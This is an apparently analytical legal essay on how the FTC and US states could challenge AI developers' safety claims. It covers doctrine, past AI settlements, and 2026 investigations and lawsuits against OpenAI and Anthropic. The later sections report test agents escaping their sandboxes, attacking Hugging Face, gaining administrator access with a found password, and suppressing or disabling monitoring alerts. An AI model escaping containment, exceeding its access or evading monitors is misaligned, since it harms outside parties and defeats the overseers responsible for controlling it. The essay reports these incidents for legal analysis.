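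Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has controlled OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company that sells ChatGPT. The FTC can clearly act against the company. To act against the Foundation, it would need an argument like the one in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), in which the Supreme Court let the agency pursue a nonprofit because it provided substantial economic benefits to its members, who were dentists in private practice. The Foundation has no such members and is supposed to spend its gains on charitable work, so the FTC would probably have to show that the Foundation and the company operated as one business. This will seldom matter, because the company publishes most of the safety claims. It could matter if the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the company's safety decisions, publicly vouched for a model. Even then,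 the simplest case would be against the company for repeating the endorsement in its marketing.

The limit on nonprofits also affects METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC's 2026 investigation covers METR as well as the large developers. The agency can demand documents from anyone who may hold relevant evidence, including a charity, but suing METR for deception would be much harder. METR's test records could still help the FTC check developers' claims about their models.

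Businesses can count as consumers under the FTC Act. The Act does not define "consumer," and courts have let the FTC protect small companies and other organizations that buy goods and services. In *FTC v. IFC Credit Corp.* (2008), a federal judge rejected a finance company's argument that its business customers fell outside the Act. The agency still uses this power, as in its case against Air AI, which allegedly misled entrepreneurs and small businesses about the earnings and refunds they could expect (DiResta, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, 2026). A hospital or software company that buys access to an AI model can therefore count as a deceived consumer, though the FTC would consider how such a buyer would understand the claim.

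### Harm to people who never used the product

A deception case depends on people whom the claim could mislead. Suppose a developer exaggerates its safeguards and its AI agent then breaks into the computer of someone who never read the claim or bought anything because of it. Unfairness fits this harm better, because the FTC does not have to prove that a statement was false. It must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

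Courts have accepted unfairness cases in which the victims were not the company's customers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a website let people create checks without adequately verifying that they controlled the bank accounts, and fraudsters used it to draw on other people's accounts. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), a website sold private telephone records. In 2023 the FTC used the same theory in an AI case, accusing the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition software that wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves. The shoppers had not chosen the software. Rite Aid settled and agreed to a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance.

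International Harvester made tractors that could spray hot fuel on the operator if someone opened the fuel cap at the wrong moment. Accidents were extremely rare, but at least one person died. In 1984, the FTC decided that the company's failure to give an effective warning was unfair but not deceptive, because the company had made no misleading claim about the hazard. A developer could face a similar argument if it knows that its agent occasionally does something dangerous but does not disclose this.

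Anthropic's share-offering prospectus describes an incident that shows how hard the test could be to apply. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that four models got out of their testing environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An error during security testing with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator rights over an outsider's system, where it saw one person's personal information. Anthropic says that it has told all the affected parties and that nothing suggested the models were trying to escape human oversight.

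The person whose data the model viewed could hardly have avoided a test they knew nothing about. Security testing has real benefits, but Anthropic could have had them with the internet connection switched off, as it intended. Injury is the difficult element because viewing one person's data is a small harm, so the FTC would probably emphasize what a model with administrator control could have done. Anthropic would answer that a single configuration error is not a practice.

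The test is even harder to apply to catastrophic risk, because the injury has not happened and may be improbable. In its 2016 decision against LabMD, a medical laboratory that had exposed a file of patient data, the FTC reasoned that a practice can be unfair if the potential injury is large, even when its probability is low. A federal appeals court doubted this reasoning when it put the order on hold, because it did not read "likely" to include something with a low likelihood. The court later set the order aside on another ground, which left the question open. A developer accused of creating a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster would cite the court's reading of "likely".

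The two theories can overlap. If a customer suffers harm after relying on a false assurance, the assurance helps explain why the customer could not reasonably avoid the harm. The appeals court in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a case about stolen hotel records, made a similar point about the company's privacy policy.

### Orders first, penalties later

The FTC can bring a case before its own administrative judge. The commissioners decide any appeal, and a federal court can review their decision. If the case succeeds, it ends in an order to stop the unlawful practice. The agency can instead ask a federal judge for an injunction, which is faster when a false claim is still causing harm.

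For decades the agency also recovered money under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which authorizes injunctions. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), which concerned a $1.27 billion award against a payday-lending business, the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) does not authorize courts to order repayment. The FTC can still seek money under Section 19, but in an ordinary deception case it must first win an administrative order and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

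This protects a careless but sincere developer from much of the cost of a violation. The FTC can order the company to stop making a claim that its staff believed without properly testing it, but would find it much harder to get customers' money back.

The FTC can obtain money more easily when a company has also broken a specific FTC rule. The agency accused Air AI of violating its rules on telemarketing and business opportunities, and DiResta reports that the proposed order includes an $18 million judgment. Companies can also agree to pay in a settlement. One media conglomerate agreed to pay $880,000 over an advertising service called "Active Listening", which supposedly used AI to target advertisements based on conversations near people's devices. DiResta reports that, according to the FTC, the service did not listen to anyone and instead resold email lists.

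Civil penalties, which go to the government, are generally unavailable for a first deception violation. The main exceptions are violations of an FTC rule and practices that the company knows the FTC has already found unlawful in a litigated case. The agency can establish that knowledge by sending the company a notice of such decisions. In April 2023 it sent a notice on unsupported product claims, including claims about safety features, to about 670 companies, most of which sold health products. The FTC could send a similar notice to AI developers and seek penalties for later violations, although a developer would argue that decisions about medicines and tires gave it little warning about claims on model testing.

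Once a company is under an order, each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088. That maximum dates from January 2025 because the government skipped its usual inflation adjustment in 2026. Each day of a continuing violation can count separately, so a forbidden claim that stayed on a website for 30 days would cost up to about $1.6 million, which a large developer could easily afford. Other ways of counting violations produce much larger totals. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 over alleged violations of an earlier privacy order. Google's $22.5 million payment over its Safari assurances was also a penalty for allegedly violating an existing order.

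FTC administrative orders usually last 20 years, so a developer's first settlement could affect how it describes many later models. Google and Meta are already under privacy orders from older cases. A false privacy claim about one of their AI products could therefore bring penalties immediately, while a false claim about its biological risks probably could not.

An order also has to be specific. The appeals court set aside the LabMD order in 2018 because it required the laboratory to maintain "reasonable" data security without specifying the measures needed. An order to "make the model safe" would have the same defect. The FTC could more easily defend an order that barred a developer from advertising a safety test unless it had run the test on the released version and kept the results.

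### What the AI cases have in common

Four settlements show how the FTC handles specific claims about AI. No court ruled on the agency's allegations in any of them.

Evolv sold weapons scanners to schools, hospitals and stadiums, and advertised that its AI detected all weapons while ignoring harmless items. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that the scanners had missed weapons in schools, including a seven-inch knife later used to stab a student, and had set off alarms for laptops and binders. After the stabbing, according to the complaint, school officials increased the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate reached 50%. A chatbot developer faces the same trade-off if it advertises a filter that stops dangerous requests and never interferes with ordinary ones. The FTC's order included no fine, but it bars Evolv from making unsupported detection claims and required it to let certain schools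 cancel their contracts.

IntelliVision claimed that its facial recognition software had "zero gender or racial bias", was among the most accurate on the market and was trained on millions of faces. The FTC alleged in December 2024 that the training images came from only about 100,000 people and that error rates in government tests varied by sex and region of birth. The order requires the company to have competent and reliable testing before it makes claims about accuracy or bias. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, supported the case but wrote separately that the FTC was not adopting its own definition of bias and that the company needed evidence for the claim it had made. The meaning of "safe" is at least as contested as that of "unbiased", and by the same reasoning the FTC could challenge a safety claim without first deciding what safety means.

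The Workado case concerned more than the claim that the company's AI-text detector was 98% accurate. According to DiResta, Workado also allegedly said it had improved the tool's accuracy for average users by developing it with many kinds of text, such as Wikipedia entries and blog posts. The training data was allegedly academic, which contradicted both claims. The final order, approved in August 2025, forbids false or unsupported claims about the product and requires Workado to keep the evidence for its performance claims.

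DoNotPay called its subscription service "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal work. In an order completed in February 2025, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop claiming without evidence that its service performed like a professional. By the same reasoning, a developer that says its model reviews code "like a senior security engineer" would need to have compared the model's reviews with those of such engineers.

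None of these companies trains frontier models, and none of the claims involved catastrophic risk. Each case concerned a statement about an existing product that the FTC could check against test results or training records, or challenge because there were none. The FTC could easily treat a developer's claim that its teen filter blocks all sexual roleplay the same way. With a claim like "Our safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm," the FTC would first have to establish what "sufficiently" conveyed to customers and what evidence would support the claim.

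### The Rytr reversal

The FTC has also decided that one of its own AI cases, against Rytr, went too far. Rytr sold a service that could write customer reviews, among many other kinds of text. In 2024 the agency, then under Democratic leadership, alleged that the service was unfair and gave users the means to deceive others, because it could generate large numbers of detailed reviews with no basis in what the user had typed. Rytr settled and accepted an order barring it from offering a review-writing service. Ferguson dissented, objecting to condemning a tool "merely because of the possibility that someone might use it for fraud".

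In December 2025, with Ferguson now chair, the FTC set aside the Rytr order. It did so under the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed the agency to review past orders and investigations for theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC concluded that the complaint had not described a violation of Section 5. As DiResta explains, the complaint did not allege that Rytr had written deceptive marketing itself, that its product was inherently deceptive, or that it knew or had reason to know that users would break the law with it.

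The reversal makes it hard for the present FTC to argue that releasing a capable model is unlawful just because criminals might misuse it. It does not protect a developer that lies about its safeguards. The reversal's reasoning about knowledge could also hurt frontier developers, because Rytr had apparently not documented how people would abuse its product, whereas a system card may describe expected misuse in detail. A developer also cannot blame a dishonest user when its agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter.

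The FTC set these limits itself, without a court ruling, and a later commission could change them. DiResta sees a "dual approach" in which the agency does less about what AI products can do but still pursues false claims about them. The 2026 investigation may not fit that description, because it reportedly covers safety incidents as well as marketing.

### The 2026 investigation

The FTC opened its investigation in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the investigation was already under way when OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had breached Hugging Face. The breach therefore did not start the investigation, although it may have sped it up.

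The New York Post first reported the investigation on September 30. An agency spokesperson then confirmed that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential safety risks. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), a summary of the CBS and ABC reports, noted that neither report described the specific conduct under examination or named every company involved.

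According to *美FTC被曝加大对Anthropic、OpenAI等AI巨头调查力度，官员称不会妨碍AI主导地位*, by the Chinese financial journalist 杨, an unnamed senior FTC official also told the Post that existing law was sufficient, that the agency wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI, and that it was not asking the companies to stop or change anything at that stage. These remarks are consistent with the Rytr decision but do not commit the agency to anything.

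On October 14 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson confirmed them the next day and said the agency was looking for information about potential consumer-protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency declined to say more. Most of the detail comes from one unnamed person who spoke to Axios for *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). This source said each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The source also said the FTC planned to make top executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organizations later.

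Anthropic's prospectus partly supports this account. In it, the company told investors that the demand sought material on consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security, as Almazora reported. This is better evidence than an anonymous description because a company can face liability for misleading investors in such a filing. OpenAI said that safety was a top priority and that it would "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

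If the source is right about the marketing materials, the FTC could build a deception case by comparing what the companies told customers with the companies' own incident records. Those records could also support an unfairness case on behalf of outsiders whose systems or data the models reached. The agency has not said which theory it is pursuing, if it has chosen one.

On October 26 the FTC sent demands for testimony to Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to Curi and said that individuals at other AI companies had also received them, without naming anyone. Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that day. It had warned them that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models.

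Anthropic also said in its filing that it faced disproportionate government scrutiny, and warned that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Curi thought the testimony demands appeared to confirm the warning. Ferguson's public comments also give it some support. Walker reported that Ferguson has accused AI firms of trying to panic Americans into backing regulations that would serve as a "moat" against smaller competitors. Anthropic has been among the loudest advocates of regulation.

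The known facts do not establish that the FTC singled Anthropic out. OpenAI received a document demand on the same day, and the agency says people at other companies must testify. Anthropic's disclosures about its models would give any consumer regulator a reason to ask questions. Companies also have an incentive to list every plausible danger in a prospectus, since investors may sue over any they omit. Comparing the demands would be more informative, but the FTC has not published them.

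By early December 2026, the FTC had announced no complaint against, or settlement with, either company. If either company petitions the agency to narrow or cancel a demand, the FTC will normally publish the petition.

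## State attorneys general and consumer-protection suits

State attorneys general began policing AI accuracy claims well before the FTC investigated OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts patient summaries for doctors and nurses. At least four major Texas hospitals used it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. (A hallucination is a false statement that the software presents as fact.) Attorney General Ken Paxton called the company's error figures "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figures, and no court ruled on whether they were accurate.

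The advertised rate is hard to interpret without a definition of "severe" and of the unit counted in the 100,000. Pieces had reportedly produced more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate applied to each summary, fewer than about 54 should have contained a severe error. To support that rate with 95% confidence, the company would have needed to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors.

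Texas's settlement with Pieces, a healthcare AI firm, required the company to disclose clearly what its metrics meant or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The agreement lasts five years, but Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that Texas could end it after one year on request. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024), but the company told Healthcare Dive that this was not a financial settlement. The agreement is an "assurance of voluntary compliance", which under Texas law is not an admission of a violation. If Pieces breaks the assurance, the state can use the breach as initial proof that the company broke the law.

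Texas got these terms without establishing the true error rate or finding an injured patient. An attorney general could similarly demand that a frontier developer that advertises a model as resisting 98% of attacks either disclose which attacks it tested or let an auditor check the claim.

### What state law adds to the FTC Act

Every state has a consumer-protection statute, and many follow the FTC's approach to deception. Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act uses much the same test and requires courts to give "great weight" to how the FTC and federal courts read the FTC Act. If courts accept the narrow reading the FTC is urging in the oil companies' case, OpenAI can cite that reading in Florida.

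Florida defines unfairness more broadly than the FTC does. Its courts can find a practice unfair if it offends public policy and is immoral, unethical or oppressive. The FTC dropped that moral test in 1980 in favor of one based on injury.

The states' main advantage over the FTC is the money they can seek. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception violation, whereas Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, including the first. Under Florida's statute, a violation is willful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. This covers carelessness, so a developer that sincerely believed its safety claim but ignored test results that contradicted it could have to pay. States can also seek restitution in the same lawsuit, avoiding the FTC's two-step process.

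Florida's statute also expressly covers nonprofits, and the state has named the OpenAI Foundation, which the FTC would struggle to reach, as a defendant.

An attorney general can usually sue in the state's own courts, before a local judge and sometimes a local jury. Large companies often prefer federal court, but they need a legal reason to move a case there. The usual reason, that the two sides are citizens of different states, does not apply here because a state government is not a citizen of any state. Florida also disclaimed every federal claim, which makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the case is really about federal law.

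Courts in other states can probably hear claims against OpenAI, even though it is based in San Francisco and its companies are organized in Delaware. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the Supreme Court let states hear claims against an out-of-state company that regularly served the local market, when the claims related to that business. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. The OpenAI entities that only own or oversee others have a better argument for dismissal than the one that runs ChatGPT.

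### Florida's complaint against OpenAI and Altman

Kentucky brought the first state action against an AI chatbot earlier in 2026, when it sued the company behind Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). On June 1, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), filed in Highlands County, names five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants.

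Four of the complaint's ten counts rest on the consumer-protection statute. They allege unfair practices, unconscionable practices, deceptive practices, and the collection of personal data from children under 13 without parental consent. The other six allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation, and public nuisance (conduct that harms the community at large).

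In the deception count, the state accuses OpenAI of falsely presenting ChatGPT as safe, capable of complex tasks and adequately tested. It also alleges that the chatbot misleads people by writing as if it had human feelings, and that OpenAI failed to warn of the chatbot's dangers. The state claims direct knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements. It alleges everything else "upon information and belief", meaning it has not confirmed those facts firsthand. Much of its evidence comes from news articles, academic studies and other people's lawsuits.

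The complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's parental-controls page, which reads "Built with safety in mind," according to News From The States. The state responds "Not so" in its first numbered paragraph. The table lists each of the main statements with the state's evidence against it and a prediction of how a court would classify it.

| OpenAI's statement | Evidence the state cites | Fact or puffery? |
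|---|---|---|
| Parental controls are "Built with safety in mind" | Parents must choose to link accounts, and receive alerts only in "limited situations" | Mostly puffery |
| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | The free version does not check ages; researchers posing as teenagers obtained self-harm plans and suicide notes | Mostly factual |
| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI dissolved safety teams and rushed a launch | Puffery |
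| GPT-5 is a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | ChatGPT gave wrong tax advice and invented legal cases | Probably puffery |
| Deep research "produces cited, structured outputs" | Courts fined lawyers who filed invented cases | Factual |
| ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on data science tasks | None about those tasks | Factual |

The claim about teenagers gives Florida its best chance. "Helps" leaves room for some failures, but "by default" means that the protections work without any action from parents, and an investigator can check whether they do.

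But the state's evidence on this point is less complete than it looks. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose suicide the complaint describes in detail, died in April 2025, and the researchers who posed as teenagers published their findings that August. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September, so a court will want to know how ChatGPT behaved after that, when OpenAI was advertising the new protections. Several of the other studies covered AI chatbots in general and do not show how often ChatGPT fails.

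The phrase "core to our mission" is too vague to disprove, but Florida's complaint also includes a promise that a court can check because it specifies a number. OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control very capable AI, and allegedly gave the team only 1% to 2%, mostly on its oldest machines. Florida would still have to explain why the promise mattered to someone choosing a chatbot.

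The remark about Ph.D.-level experts closely resembles "Like an expert in your pocket", which Sayyed classed as puffery. The remark would be riskier if OpenAI placed it beside test scores, because readers might then take "Ph.D. level" as a measured result. The data science claim is the most precise of the six, and the complaint does not rebut it. Florida cites a study that found errors in about 45% of chatbots' answers about world events, but a model can be bad at summarizing the news and still beat people at data analysis.

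Florida also objects to what the advertisements leave out. One campaign showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and did not mention that it makes mistakes. OpenAI can point to its notice under the message box that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information. But customers see that notice only after the advertisement has persuaded them to use ChatGPT, and a general warning about mistakes would not lead a parent to expect ChatGPT to give advice on self-harm.

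### The claim of adequate testing

The state's evidence about testing concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned that Google was about to launch a new model and moved its own launch to the day before Google's. It then allegedly replaced months of safety testing with one week. The complaint quotes an employee who said staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. It also says that OpenAI's preparedness team, which evaluates catastrophic risks, later admitted the process was "squeezed".

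If this is accurate, OpenAI tested the model badly. To prove deception, Florida must also show that OpenAI told consumers something different, and the complaint's written allegations do not identify a sentence in which the company described its testing to them. The closest is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which Florida says required extensive evaluation and outside auditors for high-risk systems. OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium risk overall, so it can argue that those requirements did not apply.

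The tests also did not closely match the injuries. The framework at that time covered hacking, weapons, persuasion and a model's ability to act autonomously, so OpenAI could have spent months on those tests without learning how GPT-4o would respond to a suicidal teenager.

An implied claim would give Florida a stronger case. A parent who reads that ChatGPT keeps teenagers safe by default would reasonably assume that OpenAI had tested how the chatbot handles conversations about self-harm. If OpenAI's records show little such testing, the company lacked a reasonable basis for the claim, regardless of its work on hacking and weapons risks. The state would need those records, and it can demand them if the case survives a motion to dismiss.

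### Altman's liability and the size of the penalties

Florida seeks to hold Altman personally liable on nine of the ten counts, all except fraudulent misrepresentation, which it brings only against the companies. His position as chief executive is not enough to make him liable. Under *KC Leisure v. Haber* (2008), a Florida appeals court decision, a person can be liable for a company's deceptive practices if they took part in them directly. The complaint therefore alleges that Altman chose which ChatGPT features went into production and personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time to test GPT-4o. It also attributes the Ph.D. slogan to him.

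The allegation about overruling staff is the most useful because it connects Altman to a specific decision about a product. Many more pages of the complaint cover his reputation for dishonesty, including disputes at two earlier companies and his firing by the OpenAI board in November 2023 for not being candid with it. That history may affect how a jury sees him, but a lie to a board member is not a deceptive statement to a Florida consumer. Altman can also contest the court's jurisdiction over him. Under *Calder v. Jones* (1984), a court must assess each defendant's own connection to the state, so OpenAI's millions of Florida users do not by themselves establish jurisdiction over its chief executive.

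The maximum penalty depends on what counts as one violation. If OpenAI ran 50 deceptive advertisements and the court counted each one as a violation, the limit would be $500,000. If the court counted one violation for each of a million Florida users, the limit would be $10 billion. A judge would be unlikely to impose anything near that amount, and the Constitution forbids excessive fines. But the uncertainty gives a company a strong reason to settle.

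### The suits of October 14

On June 12, less than two weeks after Florida sued, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The subpoena covered advertising, health data, the treatment of minors, and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI said it would engage constructively. In August, after OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, 15 states sought an explanation, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026).

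On October 14, eight states (Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) each sued OpenAI in their own courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states share counsel and that the complaints contain long identical passages. The suits are legally separate, so one state could win and another lose with nearly the same complaint.

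Their main charge is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe without a basis. They accuse it of creating a false appearance of safety with its nonprofit origins, the unfulfilled computing pledge and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. An age rating is a good target because it is a specific statement to parents as they decide whether to allow a download.

According to Bernard and Hendrix's summary of the complaints, the states allege that OpenAI moved from one release to the next with insufficient safety testing, even though whistleblowers and other insiders had given it reason to know about the dangers. A pattern would be harder for OpenAI to explain away than a single rushed launch in 2024, and it would support the argument that the company knew or should have known that its assurances were unreliable. But the states need a standard for what counts as "insufficient," so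 they will do better where they can compare a specific assurance with the tests behind it.

Iowa added a separate count alleging that OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents was itself dangerous, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a security test. This count is closer to an unfairness claim than a deception claim.

The Arkansas complaint, case 23cv-26-2984 in Faulkner County, shows how much a state can request. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state sued eight OpenAI firms under its deceptive-practices law and a children's privacy law. The state seeks $10,000 per violation, another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person, refunds for users, and damages. It also asks the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that the safeguards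 work, and to ban self-improving models until OpenAI can show they will act in line with human values.

The financial requests are ordinary for this kind of case. The restrictions on research go much further than usual, because a court that finds a statement false normally orders the company to stop making it. A county judge would supervise research in other states because of what OpenAI told people in Arkansas. The phrase "in line with human values" is even vaguer than the wording that led a court to throw out the FTC's LabMD order. The state has a better argument for a narrower order requiring outside confirmation before OpenAI advertises a safeguard, which is close to what Texas got from Pieces.

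OpenAI replied that it had "built industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. In the statement, quoted in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI listed parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model protections, conceded that no system can be perfect, and asked for policies that apply to the whole industry. The reply does not address the alleged gap between OpenAI's claims and its testing, and it is itself a new safety claim. "Industry-leading" may be puffery by itself, but a regulator can check whether competitors lack the same protections.

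Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on October 23, again under consumer-protection law, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). At least 11 states, including California, are now suing the company.

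No court appears to have ruled on the merits of any of these claims. The first important decision could come in Florida, where the state asked a court in September to halt ChatGPT's development while its case continues. Reports of the October suits mention the request but no ruling on it.

### How far the Meta cases are a guide

Recent results give states reason to think such suits can recover large sums. Newsroom America, summarizing a report by the technology newsletter Platformer, says the same consumer-protection strategy won $942 million from Meta. The Next Web (2026) reports that juries in New Mexico and California awarded a combined $381 million against Meta and Google in March over social media addiction in minors. These figures may overlap, so they should not be added. Meta also reached a large settlement with states in August. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026),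 on the litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, puts it at $16.7 billion, but a blog is weak support for such a large sum.

The comparison works best for ChatGPT's teenage users. In both sets of cases, states accuse a company of telling parents that a product was safe while designing it to keep children engaged. OpenAI may have a weaker defense in one respect, because ChatGPT writes its own answers. Social media companies have long relied on Section 230, a federal law that protects them from liability for what their users post. The Next Web reports that courts have rejected this defense for chatbots.

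Meta faced a much larger coalition, however, with 42 attorneys general joining the litigation in 2023. Those states could also draw on internal research that a whistleblower leaked in 2021, including studies of how Instagram affected teenagers. The OpenAI complaints rely more on press reports and the company's disclosures about its own agents. The 42-state subpoena may produce better evidence, but an investigation that large can take years.

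The Meta cases offer even less guidance on frontier safety claims. They concerned a finished product that children used every day, and nobody asked a court to stop Meta from doing research. A jury that heard how Instagram affected teenagers did not have to decide how much testing an autonomous agent needs or whether that testing mattered to an ordinary subscriber.

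## California's 2026 suit over OpenAI's testing

Unlike the Florida suit and the October suits, which mainly concern ChatGPT, California's suit concerns experiments inside OpenAI that customers never saw. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed *People v. OpenAI Foundation* in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, against the Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. He alleges that they misled the public about how carefully they test unreleased models, and that the testing put people in danger.

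The case grew out of an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on July 16, five days before OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

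Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on September 30, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). California sued less than seven weeks later. The BBC thought this was the first state suit over the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), although Iowa's October complaint had already included a count about it.

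### The assurances and the alleged facts

The introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* paraphrases OpenAI's assurances. A judge will need the original sentences and their dates, because a small difference in wording can decide whether a statement is a factual claim or puffery. The table's last column is a prediction of how easily a court could check each assurance.

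| Assurance, as the state describes it | What the state alleges | Can a court check it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight | For weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment; it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later | Yes, especially "constant" |
| Its test environments were strong enough to keep models from breaking out | The environment was flawed and exploitable, and OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | Yes |
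| It monitored its models robustly | It did not set up the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for | Partly; "robust" is vague, but the framework may be more specific |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately omitted or removed protections during experiments and training | Partly; "appropriate" is vague, "throughout" is not |

The allegation about the Preparedness Framework comes from Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint. In the complaint's introduction, the state alleges more broadly that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

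The claim of constant oversight is California's best target. It should be possible to tell from OpenAI's logs whether anyone was watching the tests, and a company that learns of an attack from the victim was probably not monitoring closely. But the phrase "ignored or missed" covers two different possibilities. If staff saw the warning signs and carried on, OpenAI had reason to know that its assurance was false. If the monitoring never alerted anyone to the signs, OpenAI may have believed what it told the public, and the state's case would be that the claim was careless.

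The figure of more than 80 losses of control is harder to interpret. California says OpenAI admitted the figure to the attorney general's office, but, as Bot Mutiny noted, the Guardian's report on the suit did not explain what the incidents were. "Loss of control" could cover anything from an agent saving a file in the wrong place to one breaking into another company's systems. A single escape would contradict an assurance that models cannot escape. For a weaker assurance, such as "we test in secure environments", a court would want to know whether OpenAI had run a thousand tests or ten million.

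When OpenAI found each incident also matters. The number would partly support what OpenAI said about monitoring if its monitors caught most of the 80 within minutes, but would badly undermine that claim if staff found them months later while searching old logs.

The allegation about missing safeguards is weaker. A test of hacking ability has to let the model try to hack, and OpenAI's system cards have described dangerous-capability tests on versions of its models trained not to refuse. A reader of those cards would not expect the public product's filters to operate during these tests. California would do better to argue that OpenAI removed the filters without strengthening the containment around the models.

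The complaint also cites two of OpenAI's own later publications, according to Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published a finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. This is useful evidence about the monitoring, but California has to connect it to the date of each assurance. A weakness that OpenAI discovered in October does not prove that it misdescribed its monitoring in May unless the weakness already existed then.

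### Who heard them, and why they might care

California says OpenAI misled its customers and the public. Business customers have the most obvious reason to care, because they connect OpenAI's models to their own files and systems and need to know whether the company can control what it builds. The state alleges that experimental agents also gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. If those systems held customer data, a claim that testing was secure also implied that the data was safe.

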